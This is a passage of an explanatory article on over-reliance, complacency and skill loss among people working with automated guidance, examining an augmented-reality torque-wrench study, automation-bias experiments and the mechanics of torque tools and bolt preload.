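# Over-reliance and skill loss in people who work under automated guidance

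## What guidance systems do and how over-reliance is measured

A guidance system is a device or program that signals which action a person should take next, where to take it, or when to stop, while the person still performs the action. In *Enhancing Performance in Bolt Torque Tightening Using a Connected Torque Wrench*, Fau, Ghobrial and colleagues (2025) describe one for tightening bolts. A worker puts on a headset and sees an arrow over one bolt in a metal plate. The worker sets a wrench on that bolt and pulls until the wrench buzzes. A green cylinder then appears over the bolt, and an arrow marks the next one.

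Augmented reality (AR) lays graphics like these over the view of the real scene, using a headset, projector or screen. Surgeons, pilots and doctors who perform colonoscopies use comparable aids. Such tools have long raised two worries. One is that people stop checking for themselves and so follow the system when it is wrong. The other is that they get worse at the work, or never learn it, and that nobody finds out until the system is gone. The two worries require different tests, and people can easily mistake a result on one for a result on the other.

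### What the worker no longer does

In the paper-based method that Fau and colleagues used for comparison, the worker reads the order of the screws off a sheet, finds each screw on a diagram, enters the torque (the turning force on a fastener, in newton metres, N·m) in a phone app, and writes down the value reached. The headset version automates nearly all of these steps. The program sets the order, and an arrow shows where each screw is. Software tracks the wrench, identifies the screw it is on and sends it the matching torque, so the worker doesn't have to enter it. A green cylinder marks each finished screw, and at the end the program saves a report of the torque on every screw.

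A guidance system can take over some or all of these five functions: choosing the step, locating it, setting the tool, judging completion and keeping the record. *Optimizing Multitask Industrial Processes with Predictive Action Guidance* (Mehta, Arvind and colleagues, 2025) deals mostly with choosing the step. It describes a program that predicts the worker's next action from video shot from the worker's viewpoint. The program compares its five most likely predictions with a graph of which actions usually followed which in earlier recordings, and recommends a step that both support. It also flags departures from the usual order. Because its recommendations are statistical guesses, it could flag an unusual but perfectly good order of work. The bolt sequence, by contrast, is a list that somebody wrote down, so a mistake in it will reach every worker on every unit.

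Knowing exactly what the software measures is especially useful when it judges whether a step is complete. In the bolt system, the marker turns green when the tip of the wrench is within a set distance of the screw head and the torque has reached the programmed value. If a damaged thread binds early, both conditions could be met while the joint is still loose. The worker might feel something wrong in the pull of the wrench, or might miss it after getting used to waiting for green.

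### The vocabulary

Over-reliance means following or trusting a system more than its reliability and the consequences of an error justify. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse and said it could lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. The terms complacency and automation bias refer to roughly the same problems.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than the situation warrants. For example, after a month of correct green markers, a fitter stops glancing at the torque reading. Parasuraman and Manzey found in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is using a system's output instead of finding and weighing information oneself, as when the fitter tightens the marked screw without opening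 the drawing. The two overlap a good deal, since not opening the drawing is also a failure to check.

Two kinds of error can follow. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a fitter leaves the last screw loose because no arrow appeared over it. A commission error is acting on a wrong prompt although other evidence contradicts it, as when a fitter tightens the marked screw even though the drawing in their hand puts it at a later stage. Inattentional blindness is a separate problem, in which a person fails to notice a visible but unexpected object while attending to something else. It can happen without a faulty prompt, as when a fitter who is following arrows does not see a crack running across the plate.

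The other terms concern learning. Augmented feedback is information about one's performance that comes from a device or instructor rather than one's own senses, such as the buzz of the wrench at 5 N·m as opposed to the resistance felt in the arm. A retention test is a later test without the guidance, which shows what the person has learned. Skill loss is a decline in unaided performance of something the person could once do. For example, a mechanic who used to tighten a flange in the right order from memory needs the sheet after a year of following arrows. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because guidance was present from the start, like an apprentice who trained on the headset and cannot read the drawing. Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, make the same distinction for doctors, calling skill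 loss "deskilling". Demonstrating skill loss requires a measurement from before the guidance arrived, which does not exist for the apprentice.

### Three measurements

Suppose that fitters with a headset make fewer mistakes than fitters with paper instructions. This comparison measures performance with guidance, but not how the fitters do when the headset gives wrong instructions or no instructions, or after someone takes it away.

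Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, took all three measurements on the same people. Fifty-six engineering students ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule and had to diagnose and repair its faults over five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, while three of the four groups had a diagnostic aid in the middle blocks. One aid gave only a diagnosis, and another also listed the actions to carry out. The third went beyond guidance and carried out the actions itself once the student agreed.

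With the aids, correct diagnoses rose from between 81 and 86 per cent to about 100 per cent, compared with 91 per cent in the group that worked by hand throughout. In the fourth block, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Eighteen of the 42 aided students followed it, although the experimenters had warned them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. In the last block, without the aids, the aided students diagnosed faults as accurately as at the start and did so faster, probably through practice. The only sign of skill loss was that students whose aid had carried out the repairs for them had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range, while the other aided students had improved. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and two hours with an aid is far too short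 to reveal much about skill loss over years.

The same experiment shows why counting errors is a poor way to measure how much people check. Manzey and colleagues determined in advance which readings a student would need to verify each diagnosis, and logged which ones the student opened. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading that contradicted it. They spent no longer on each reading than they did during an ordinary fault, whereas the students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues compare this to looking without seeing. It resembles inattentional blindness, except that these students chose to open the readings.

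Separate trials are needed to test how people respond when an aid fails to alert them to an event. In the NASA study *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, people with an aid responded correctly to 88.67 per cent of ordinary events, compared with 83.68 per cent for people without one. However, a comparison of the two groups on identical events showed that having the aid also led to omission errors, in which people miss events that the aid does not flag.

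A person may also score low under wrong guidance only because they were already weak at the task. To account for this, Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, records one answer before the advice and another after it. On trials where the advice is wrong, let B be the share of first answers that are correct and F the share of final answers that are correct. The change associated with the advice is F − B. A skilled fitter who picks the right screw on 90 of 100 such trials before seeing an arrow, and on 60 after, has a change of −30 percentage points. A novice who scores 60 both times has the same final score as the skilled fitter but a change of 0, so the arrow did not lower the novice's score.

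Somebody who ignores all advice will also show no change under misleading advice, so Liu wants every study to report the gains from correct advice as well. In the art data that Liu reanalysed, the people who held up best under misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was right. When bad guidance persists, Liu also measures how long performance stays down, using a score of one minus the average shortfall as a fraction of the person's earlier level. If two fitters both drop to 60 per cent of their earlier level, one who recovers after the first of five equal periods scores 0.92, and one who never recovers scores 0.60.

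The before-and-after method suits tasks in which people make a first judgement before they see the advice. In guided handwork, an arrow usually appears before the fitter has chosen anything, so studies will mostly need a group that does the same task without guidance, as Manzey and colleagues had.

The third measurement also needs a comparison group, and even then a poor result can have more than one explanation. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems online, some with a chatbot in a sidebar, and then took the chatbot away. In their second experiment, with 585 people in the analysis, the assisted group solved 71 per cent of the last three problems and the unassisted group solved 77 per cent. Because the unassisted group had just worked through eleven problems on its own, the gap may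 well reflect practice that the assisted group missed rather than lost ability. Some of it may also be lower effort. In the first experiment, assisted people skipped 20 per cent of the final problems, compared with 11 per cent for unassisted people, though in the second the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

The invented figures below show the three measurements for two groups of fitters. One group has worked from paper throughout, and the other has used a headset for six months. Each cell gives the share of bolts the group tightens correctly.

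| Test | Paper throughout | Headset for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's usual method, display correct | 94% | 99% |
| Same methods, on bolts that the display marks wrongly | 94% | 60% |
| Both groups on paper, headset gone | 94% | 86% |

A factory that looked only at the top row would buy the headsets, and it might be right to. If the display is wrong for one bolt in a hundred, the headset group still gets 98.6 per cent right overall. It falls behind only when the display is wrong for more than about 13 bolts in a hundred. These figures treat all errors as equally serious. If the display is wrong for one bolt in a hundred, the advantage disappears when an error on a wrongly marked bolt is about fifteen times as serious as any other. So a 40 per cent rate of commission errors does not by itself prove over-reliance, which depends on how often the system fails and how serious the consequences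 are. Without a test from six months earlier, nobody can tell from the bottom row whether the headset group's score fell to 86 or was always 86.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gives the best-known reason to expect trouble in the two lower rows. The paper discusses chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from flight decks. Its argument starts from the fact that designers automate the parts of a job that they can specify and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

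Taking over from automation requires practised physical skills. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. These skills, especially timing, deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may now be a beginner again. The operator must also be able to diagnose problems. According to Bainbridge, the knowledge needed for this develops only through use and feedback, and people retrieve it less efficiently the less often they use it. The operator will also lack a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment, which manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so they require more than the usual skill even though the operator is out of practice.

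The operator also cannot make up for this by watching closely. According to vigilance research Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the computer also decides faster than a person can, and on more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on training. In 1983 there was already some concern that operators of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual control, which their successors would not have. Nearly thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. By Bainbridge's reasoning, greater reliability does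 not solve the problem, because it leaves the operator with even less practice.

Unlike someone who only monitors a machine, a fitter guided by a headset still does the work by hand and pulls the wrench as often as one who follows a sheet of paper. Bainbridge briefly addresses this case too, writing that operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who can generate the sequence themselves, and that they get no practice in the thinking. Bainbridge also wonders how much people learn about a plant from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. If the same holds for fitters, they should lose some skills more than others. Their memory for the order and position of the screws should fade, because the display supplies both. Their skill in pulling the wrench should hold up better, except where they rely on the buzz instead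 of feeling the resistance.

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, but much of it can be tested. Researchers can measure how well operators perform unaided before and after a period of automated or guided work, and compare them with colleagues who kept practising. They can count how often operators check the guidance as a run of correct guidance gets longer. They can also test the remedy Bainbridge suggests, a short period of hands-on control in every shift, by giving it to some operators and not to others. The claim about later generations is harder to test, because people who trained twenty years apart differ in much else besides their exposure to automation. The claim that a person cannot properly judge a machine that decides better than they do is closer to logic, and it is hard to see what experiment would settle it.

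Human-factors researchers disagree about the lumberjack effect, the prediction that the more work automation takes over, the better people do on routine days and the worse they do when the automation fails. The name refers to the tall tree that falls furthest. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on expert operators doing realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator, and they consider the evidence for it weak where the work is complex. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. The objection about complexity does apply to studies like that of Manzey and colleagues, whose students had two days' experience with their simulated space capsule.

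## Tightening bolts with a headset and a connected wrench

Tightening a screw is much simpler than running a simulated space capsule, and the torque can be checked by reading a number. Fau and colleagues tested their headset and wrench on 34 staff members at a laboratory in Toulouse. They mainly measured how people perform while the guidance works, but it sometimes failed, and some participants then applied too much torque to the screws.

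### The two methods and their results

The participants were PhD students, professors, engineers and technicians aged 20 to 60. All had tightened screws before, and Fau and colleagues chose them to match the knowledge of assembly-line operators. Twelve per cent had never used a torque wrench, and 35 per cent had never used augmented or virtual reality. After some practice on a spare part, everyone did the job twice, once from paper and once with the headset. Half used paper first, so that experience from the first attempt would not favour either method on average.

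Participants worked on a metal grid with 50 threaded holes and a flange with 13. They tightened five screws on each part at two settings, 3 N·m and 5 N·m, for a total of 20 tightenings per method. All the screws were already in their holes, so participants couldn't use empty holes to work out the order. Each participant drew one of three sequences at random and used it for both methods, so they had already done the sequence once when they started the second method.

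Both methods used the same wrench, which makes a sound, vibrates and lights a red bar when the torque reaches the set value. Participants had to set that value and keep the record themselves only when they worked from paper.

| | Paper | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time for the whole job | 623 s | 339 s |
| Workload, on a scale up to 20 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 73.1 | 74.4 |
| People who made a counted error | 23 of 34 | 0 of 34 |

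The headset saved about 14 seconds per tightening. Fau and colleagues attribute this to the operator having fewer tasks, which seems right, but that doesn't establish how much the arrows contributed. A wrench that set itself and kept its own record might have saved a good part of the time even with a paper diagram. Testing a third group with that wrench and a paper diagram would have shown how much.

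Participants rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers factors including mental demand, effort and frustration. The headset score was 27 per cent lower, though both scores were low. Usability was practically the same, and participants reported needing a technician's help more often with the headset.

In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), people assisting at a simulated knee operation were also faster with AR than with a paper manual and reported a lower workload. The system helped those who had worked with the instrument sets in an operating room fewer than four times. In Toulouse, Fau and colleagues excluded anyone who had performed the sequences before. A fitter who has tightened the same flange every day for a year would probably save less time with AR.

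Paper instructions are also fairly easy to improve on. In an earlier study by part of the same group, *Effectiveness of machining equipment user guides* (Ghobrial, Seitier and colleagues, 2024), 96 engineering students loaded a new tool into a computer-controlled milling machine using the manufacturer's paper guide, a video on a tablet or an AR headset. Paper did worst on most measures. Typical times were similar with the headset and the video, but headset users' times varied more and they needed more help from the supervisor. Ghobrial and colleagues suspect that discomfort and immature hardware were the causes.

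### What counted as an error

Fau and colleagues counted three kinds of mistake. With paper, 47 per cent of participants tightened screws in the wrong order, 29 per cent picked a wrong screw, and 9 per cent forgot to change the setting in the app when the required torque changed. Some people made more than one kind of mistake. Each kind was counted only once per person, however often they made it, so the share of screws that went wrong can't be worked out from these percentages.

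The difference between 23 people and none is far too large to be chance, but some of it follows from the design. Nobody using the headset could forget to enter a torque setting, and the software fixed the order. Participants could still have put the wrench on a screw without an arrow, and none did, which is good evidence that the arrows were clear. With only 34 people, though, the true rate could be as high as about 8 per cent even when the observed rate is zero.

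The count of zero errors leaves out some that did occur. The application sometimes crashed, and the headset sometimes shifted a good deal on the wearer's head, and errors followed. Fau and colleagues blamed the prototype rather than the participants and excluded all data from these instances, without saying how many there were. Excluding them is reasonable for testing whether arrows help people find screws. But a factory deciding whether to buy the system would want those data, and so would anyone studying over-reliance, because guidance failures can show whether people notice when the guidance is wrong.

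Fau and colleagues did not count excess torque, such as 4 N·m on a 3 N·m screw, as an error, although it can damage a screw or its thread. The 100 per cent reliability they report for the headset method refers to order, location and setting. In their abstract, they present the wrench as ensuring the correct torque on each screw, but they conclude that the headset method still needs work before it matches the torque accuracy of the paper method.

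The paper does not report the over-tightening rate, how many participants over-tightened, or by how much. The data for a rate ought to exist, because the phone app stored the highest torque for each screw, the headset software saved a torque report, and the experimenters checked the torque of each tightening against the video.

### From lost tracking to excess torque

Fau and colleagues report that participants paid more rigorous attention to torque when they worked from paper. Fau and colleagues suggest this was because tracking problems made operators apply torque again, "sometimes leading to over-tightening as a reflex", and because the headset did not show the torque immediately.

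The tracking software recognises the wrench by comparing the camera image with a three-dimensional model. The wrench is mostly black and has little surface detail, so the software could lose it, particularly when it rolled about its long axis. The experimenters therefore stuck a pattern on the wrench and more patterns around the parts. They also used a type of model that lets the software find a lost wrench without the user's help. They allowed for some inaccuracy and used earlier trials to set how close the wrench had to be to the screw head for the green marker to appear.

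If the software loses track of the wrench's position during a pull, it does not confirm the tightening, even though the torque reaches 5 N·m and the wrench buzzes. No green cylinder appears, so the participant pulls again. A second pull need not over-tighten the screw if it ends at the buzz. But the participant may take the missing cylinder to mean that the first pull was too weak, and pull harder. Or the screw, already tight, may hardly turn, and the torque may pass the target before the participant reacts.

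The table separates what Fau and colleagues report from what one has to add to get the whole chain.

| Link in the chain | Basis |
|---|---|
| The software confirmed a screw only if the wrench was close enough and the set torque was reached | Their description of the system |
| Tracking of the wrench sometimes failed | Their report |
| A properly tightened screw then stayed unmarked | Inference from the two links above |
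| The participant applied torque again | Their report, with tracking problems as the cause |
| Some screws ended up too tight | Their report, without figures |
| The late reading in the headset let the hand go too far | Inference; they say only that it reduced the focus on precision |
| Participants divided their attention between two torque indicators | Their report |
| The green marker hid the excess afterwards | Inference from what the marker meant |

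The faster a person pulls the wrench, the larger the error from a delayed reading. For example, if the torque rises by 5 N·m per second and the headset runs 0.2 seconds behind, its reading is 1 N·m too low, so someone who stops when it shows 3 N·m has already applied 4 N·m. These figures are invented because Fau and colleagues do not report the delay. Khan, Zhu and colleagues, who studied delay in displays for surgeons, also warn that it can keep people from correcting their movements quickly.

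A participant could avoid this error by ignoring the headset reading and stopping at the buzz. But the wrench's own light bar also shows the torque as it rises, so participants had two readings to watch, which would have differed during a quick pull.

The colours may have added to the confusion. Fau and colleagues report that the wrench turned red when it reached the set torque, at about the moment when the headset was supposed to turn green. They do not discuss whether this bothered anyone. Legallais' *Coffret avec clé dynamométrique communicante Dynasam 4.0 petits couples 1-10 nm*, a dealer's sheet for what is probably the same model, lists orange for a tightening in progress, green for a correct one and red for an incorrect one, so Fau and colleagues may have configured their wrench differently.

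It is also unclear whether the participants could feel the wrench give way at the set torque. BBI's *Clés intelligentes Dynasam 4.0* (2021), a trade-press notice, describes wrenches in this range as giving way by 15 degrees at that point to prevent over-tightening, but Fau and colleagues mention only the sound, the vibration and the light.

The green cylinder meant that a screw had received at least the minimum required torque, so it would have looked the same for a screw at 5 N·m as for one at 7 N·m. The headset also showed the target and applied values beside the screw head, but a participant who had learned to go by the colour had little reason to read them.

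Fau and colleagues do not discuss another possible cause of excess torque. The torque setting also depended on tracking. If the software lost track of the wrench just as the required torque dropped from 5 to 3 N·m, the old setting could have stayed in place, and the buzz would have come 2 N·m too late. A participant who stopped exactly at the buzz would then have over-tightened the screw.

### Reduced attention or faulty feedback

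The over-tightening may reflect complacency. Because the headset signalled when a screw was finished, participants may have stopped watching the torque and waited for green. The paper method gives this reading some support, because it required participants to write down a torque value after every tightening, so they had to look at one 20 times. The headset removed that requirement, and participants may have stopped checking the torque as a result. *From Following to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier research to raise a similar concern that step-by-step AR may make users worse at noticing their own previous mistakes and lead them to rely on it too much.

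The evidence from Toulouse is thin. Fau and colleagues report no measure of attention, such as where people looked or how often they read the torque. People may have paid more rigorous attention with paper only because that method required it. The marker in the headset was also unreliable, and the headset session averaged less than six minutes, which is little time to get used to even a reliable one.

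The other reading is that the feedback was faulty and the participants responded to it sensibly. A participant who saw no green marker and pulled again was paying attention, but to the wrong signal. This could still be a commission error by the definitions used so far, since the buzz was evidence that the screw was tight, but it need not involve misplaced trust. The software probably did not move the arrow to the next screw until it had confirmed the current one. If so, even a participant who knew the screw was tight would have had to pull again to continue.

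Faulty feedback seems the better explanation for the over-tightening, because Fau and colleagues connect it directly with tracking failures. Reduced attention may explain the looser control of torque in general, if that occurred on screws where the tracking worked. The phrase "as a reflex" is consistent with either explanation. Both could also contribute to the same mistake, if a missing marker led a worker to pull a second time and the worker then pulled too far because they weren't watching the torque reading.

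A simple first step would be to go back to the recordings, mark every tightening during which tracking failed, and compare the highest torques on those screws with those on the other screws. If nearly all the excess torque were on the screws with failed tracking, reduced attention would explain little of it.

### An experiment that would separate them

A new experiment could cause the failures deliberately. An experimenter out of sight would confirm each screw by hand, so that tracking could not fail by accident, and would withhold the green marker on four of the 20 screws even though the torque was right. Half the participants would write down the torque after each screw, as in the paper method, and the other half would let the software record it. The wrench would log the highest torque of every pull. The experimenters would have to decide in advance how much torque is too much, for instance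 anything more than 10 per cent over the target (above 3.3 or 5.5 N·m).

If reduced attention is the cause, excess torque should also appear on the 16 screws where everything worked, and it should be less common among participants who write the values down. If faulty feedback is the cause, the excess should be concentrated on the four screws without a marker, and writing the values down should make little difference. Testing 34 participants would produce 136 of these staged failures, enough to show a large difference but perhaps not a small one.

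Another group should work from paper, with the phone app withholding its confirmation on the same four screws. If they pull the wrench again just as often and just as hard, the problem is false feedback in general and has little to do with the headset. The delay should be tested separately, by comparing a headset reading that appears at once with one that appears, say, 0.3 seconds late.

The experimenters could also give some participants a button for "this screw is tight, go on". Participants who pulled again instead of pressing the button would be believing the missing marker rather than the wrench, and only they would be over-relying on the headset. To find out whether complacency grows with time, the experimenters would have to run the experiment over weeks, with failures rare enough that people stop expecting them.

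### The proposed fixes

Fau and colleagues' first priority is better tracking and faster communication between the wrench and the headset. Both would help if faulty feedback is to blame, but showing the reading sooner will not do much if people have stopped looking at the torque.

They also point out that the software could specify a maximum torque for each screw. A screw at 7 N·m could then get a warning colour instead of a green cylinder. The wrench may already support this, as Legallais lists a user-adjustable tolerance. A warning after the pull would let the worker or an inspector find the screw, but it would not prevent the damage.

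Some participants disliked wearing the headset for long, so Fau and colleagues suggest projecting the graphics onto the parts instead. Atlas Copco, a maker of industrial tools, advertises a system that projects the screw positions onto a battery cell and continuously tracks the torque wrench. Projection removes the need for a headset, but a system that confirms screws by the wrench's position can still lose track of the wrench.

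All of this still needs testing outside the laboratory, as Fau and colleagues say, and on assemblies with bolts in several planes. *Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (Chinichian and Palm, 2026) finds that broad, dependable use of AR in manufacturing is still uncommon. There seems to be no follow-up from Toulouse yet. At a 2025 conference on mechanical assemblies, Fau and Daidié, a co-author of the bolt study, presented work on the mechanics of joints. *Stratégies de modélisation des assemblages boulonnés avec éléments technologiques* (Fau and Daidié, 2026) deals with modelling bolted joints under off-centre loads.

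The remaining proposal is to display the torque the worker applied to each screw already tightened. Fau and colleagues hope this would help operators connect the target value with the feel of the pull. It is the only one of their fixes aimed at what the worker learns. Testing it would require a retention test, in which participants pull to 5 N·m afterwards with the headset off and the wrench silent, but the experiment did not include one.

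## How torque tools tell the hand to stop

The wrench in Toulouse buzzed when a screw reached its set torque, and the person holding it had to stop pulling. Some tools slip or switch off at that point, so nobody has to react. A plain key gives no signal. These differences matter for judging over-reliance because a worker who tightens too far may have stopped paying attention, or may have had a tool that left too little time to stop.

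### Torque, friction and preload

Turning a nut stretches the bolt a little, and the stretched bolt pulls the parts together. That pull is the preload, measured in kilonewtons (kN). Preload is what holds a joint together, but torque is far easier to measure, so engineers link the two with a simple formula:

T = K · d · F

T is the torque in N·m, d the diameter of the bolt in metres and F the preload in newtons. K is a number without units that accounts for friction and the slope of the thread, and engineers find it by measurement.

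Bolt Science's *One Click or Two* reports enough data to calculate K for one bolt. The company, which tests bolted joints for clients, put a torque sensor between a wrench and its socket and a load cell inside the joint. It then tightened M12 bolts (12 mm in diameter) with the wrench set to 100 N·m. On a plain metal joint, the torque peaked at 99.9 N·m and the preload at 66.2 kN, so K was 99.9 ÷ (0.012 × 66,200), or about 0.126.

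Most of the torque goes into friction. Without friction, the work done in one turn (2πT) would equal the preload times the distance the nut advances. A standard coarse M12 thread advances 1.75 mm per turn, so about 18 N·m would have produced the 66.2 kN preload. If Bolt Science used that thread, more than 80 of the 99.9 N·m went into friction in the thread and under the nut. With 10 per cent more friction, the same torque would have produced only about 61 kN, and the wrench would still have clicked.

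Real differences can be larger. When Bolt Science put a rubber gasket in the joint, a torque of 100.1 N·m gave a preload of only 50.6 kN, which makes K about 0.165. The formula has no term for the softness of a joint, so friction was probably higher in that test, though Bolt Science doesn't discuss it. *The Pulse of Tightening*, an article in the trade magazine *Assembly*, attributes the scatter in preload to friction under the bolt head, friction in the thread and the tool itself. A better tool can reduce only the scatter that comes from the tool.

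Even with perfect tracking, a green marker at 5 N·m would confirm the torque but not the preload. A fitter who took it as proof of a sound joint would be relying on the system for something it never measured.

### What happens if the operator keeps pushing

At the set torque, the spring mechanism in a click wrench clicks and gives way by a few degrees, during which the torque stops rising. This helps only if the operator notices and stops. According to Bolt Science, an operator who overcomes the spring is using the wrench as a breaker bar, a plain lever for loosening stubborn bolts. Atlas Copco's *Correct handling and click tightening* therefore requires the operator to pull slowly enough to stop at once on the click, and not to move the tool afterwards.

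A slipping wrench, also called a cam-over wrench, has a clutch that releases at the set torque. If the operator keeps pulling, the handle turns freely. Many designs re-engage after part of a turn, so an operator who continues will load the screw repeatedly, each time up to about the set torque.

*Rotary tools for threaded fasteners* (2017), the International Organization for Standardization's current standard for testing these power tools, defines an automatic shut-off tool as one whose mechanism switches off or disconnects the power at a preset torque. A non-shut-off tool delivers torque for as long as its motor has power. A stall tool, for example, keeps pushing until it can't turn the fastener any further. If it is air-driven, the air pressure sets that limit.

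| Tool | At the set torque | If the operator keeps pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Click wrench | Clicks and gives way by a few degrees | Torque rises again once the free travel runs out |
| Slipping wrench | The clutch lets go | The handle slips and torque stays near the setting |
| Display wrench | Shows the value, lights up or buzzes | Torque rises with the pull |
| Automatic shut-off tool | Cuts or disconnects the power | Holding the trigger adds nothing, but spinning parts may already have added some torque |

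Someone who pushes carelessly on a good slipping wrench is relying on it about as much as is justified. The same habit would ruin screws with a display wrench. A fitter who switches from a slipping wrench to a display wrench may need some time to unlearn it, particularly if both make a noise at the set torque.

Shut-off tools can overshoot too. ISO's *Rotary tools for threaded fasteners* (1994), the previous edition of the standard, warns that on a hard joint, where torque builds up within a fraction of a turn, the energy of the tool's rotating parts may push the torque higher than on a softer joint. The standard therefore requires 25 readings on a hard joint and 25 on a soft one, all at the same setting. For each joint, the tester takes the mean and adds and subtracts three standard deviations. The tool's combined scatter is the difference between the highest and lowest of these limits.

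Suppose a tool averages 5.3 N·m on the hard joint and 5.0 N·m on the soft one, with a standard deviation of 0.1 N·m on both. Its limits are then 5.6 and 4.7 N·m, which gives a scatter of 0.9 N·m, or about 17 per cent of the midpoint. The tester clamps the tool rigidly in a stand so that no operator can influence the result. This is sensible for comparing tools, but the rating doesn't measure how a person will use one.

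### A second click

Many people click a torque wrench twice on the same bolt. Some want to be sure the bolt reached the set torque. Others hope to recover preload that the joint loses after tightening, as rough surfaces flatten or a gasket creeps. Opponents warn that the second click over-tightens the bolt, by 20 per cent according to one video that Bolt Science mentions.

Bolt Science tested both claims. In its quick test, the operator let the torque drop almost to zero and pulled again straight away.

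| Metal joint | First click | Second click |
|---|---|---|
| Quick second click | 99.2 N·m, 66.6 kN | 105.3 N·m, 67.7 kN |
| Second click after 5 seconds | 100.8 N·m, 64.8 kN | 100.4 N·m, 65.6 kN |

When the second click came after five seconds, the torque stayed on target and the preload hardly changed. A quick second click took the torque more than 5 per cent over the setting. Bolt Science thinks the excess would have been much greater if the torque had dropped less between the clicks. It considers even a careful second click unnecessary on a metal joint, since the joint lost only 0.6 kN of preload in the half minute after a single click.

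The quick second click added about 6 per cent to the torque but less than 2 per cent to the preload. If K had stayed the same, the preload would have risen to nearly 71 kN. Much of the extra torque probably went into getting the nut to move, because a nut at rest resists turning more than a moving one. An overshoot while the nut is still turning in one continuous pull should therefore load the bolt more than the same excess on a second pull. Anyone who analyses peak torques from an experiment like the one in Toulouse should treat the two cases separately. Similarly, the 1994 ISO standard requires testers to measure torque during tightening, because torque measured on a fastener at rest is a poor guide to its tension.

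Someone in Toulouse who pulled again because no marker appeared was in effect double-clicking. Bolt Science's results suggest this was risky mainly when the second pull came quickly.

The case for re-tightening is stronger for soft joints. After a single click, the joint with the rubber gasket lost 5.1 kN of its 50.6 kN within 30 seconds. After a second click, it lost 2.3 kN if the clicks were five seconds apart, 1.4 kN if they were a minute apart, and 1.0 kN if they were half an hour apart. For the half-hour test, however, Bolt Science gives the time of the reading as 30 seconds in one place and 30 minutes in another.

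The single-click joint lost more preload but still had more left after half a minute, at 45.5 kN. The joint with the five-second pause had only 43.8 kN because it had started lower, at 46.5 kN. The starting values differed by about twice the 2 kN that the second click recovered. Each result seems to come from a single tightening, so the tests show that re-tightening slows the loss in a soft joint, but not that it reliably leaves the bolt tighter.

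Bolt Science accepts that critics could call the tests too limited. They used one bolt size, a single bolt in each joint and no washers, although washers tend to increase the loss. On a flange with several bolts, tightening one changes the load in its neighbours, so fitters often have to go round more than once. A worker who has experience with such flanges may therefore have good reason to go back to a bolt that a display has marked as finished.

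### How far the hand overshoots

With a display wrench, the operator keeps turning for a moment after the signal. If torque builds up evenly, the excess is

extra torque = (T ÷ θ) · ω · t

where θ is the angle over which torque rises from zero to its target T, ω is the speed of turning and t is the reaction time. For illustration, take a target of 5 N·m, a speed of 60 degrees per second and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. The wrench then travels another 12 degrees.

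| Angle over which torque builds up | Extra torque | Share of target |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 2.0 N·m | 40% |
| 360° | 0.17 N·m | 3.3% |
| 720° | 0.08 N·m | 1.7% |

With the same reaction time, the same person makes a serious error on the first joint and a negligible one on the last. The excess torque as a share of the target equals the extra travel divided by the build-up angle, so it would also be 40 per cent on a 100 N·m bolt that tightened over 30 degrees.

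The 1994 ISO standard uses the angles in the first and last rows. Its hard test joint turns 27 degrees as torque rises from 10 to 100 per cent of the target, or 30 degrees in total. Its soft joint turns at least 650 degrees over the same range, or 720 in total. ISO chose the two to span the range found in practice, so a joint that needs one full turn lies between them. Atlas Copco's *ISO 5393 parameters*, a manual for test equipment, uses the same angles. The angles describe test joints for power tools, but the geometry is the same when a person tightens a joint by hand. The screws in Toulouse went into metal parts and were probably nearer the hard end.

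A wrench that gives way can absorb some of this travel. If a click wrench yields by three degrees, an operator turning it at 60 degrees per second uses that up in 0.05 seconds, well before they can react. To stop within those three degrees, they would have to pull slowly, at no more than 15 degrees per second. BBI described 15 degrees of give for wrenches in the Toulouse range, which would cover the full 12 degrees if the participants' wrench had that mechanism and it worked.

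A display that runs 0.2 seconds late would double the excess on the hard joint to 4 N·m if the worker waited for it.

People can do better than these figures by anticipating the target. Someone who watches a bar climb towards it can slow down before the bar gets there, but a buzz comes without warning unless the worker also feels the resistance build. This is harder to feel on small screws. Reaching 5 N·m with a 20-centimetre handle takes only 25 newtons at the end of the handle, about the weight of two and a half litres of water, so the arm meets little resistance. The formula leaves out both anticipation and the effect of resistance on the arm, so its results are not predictions for a particular worker.

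### Tightening by feel

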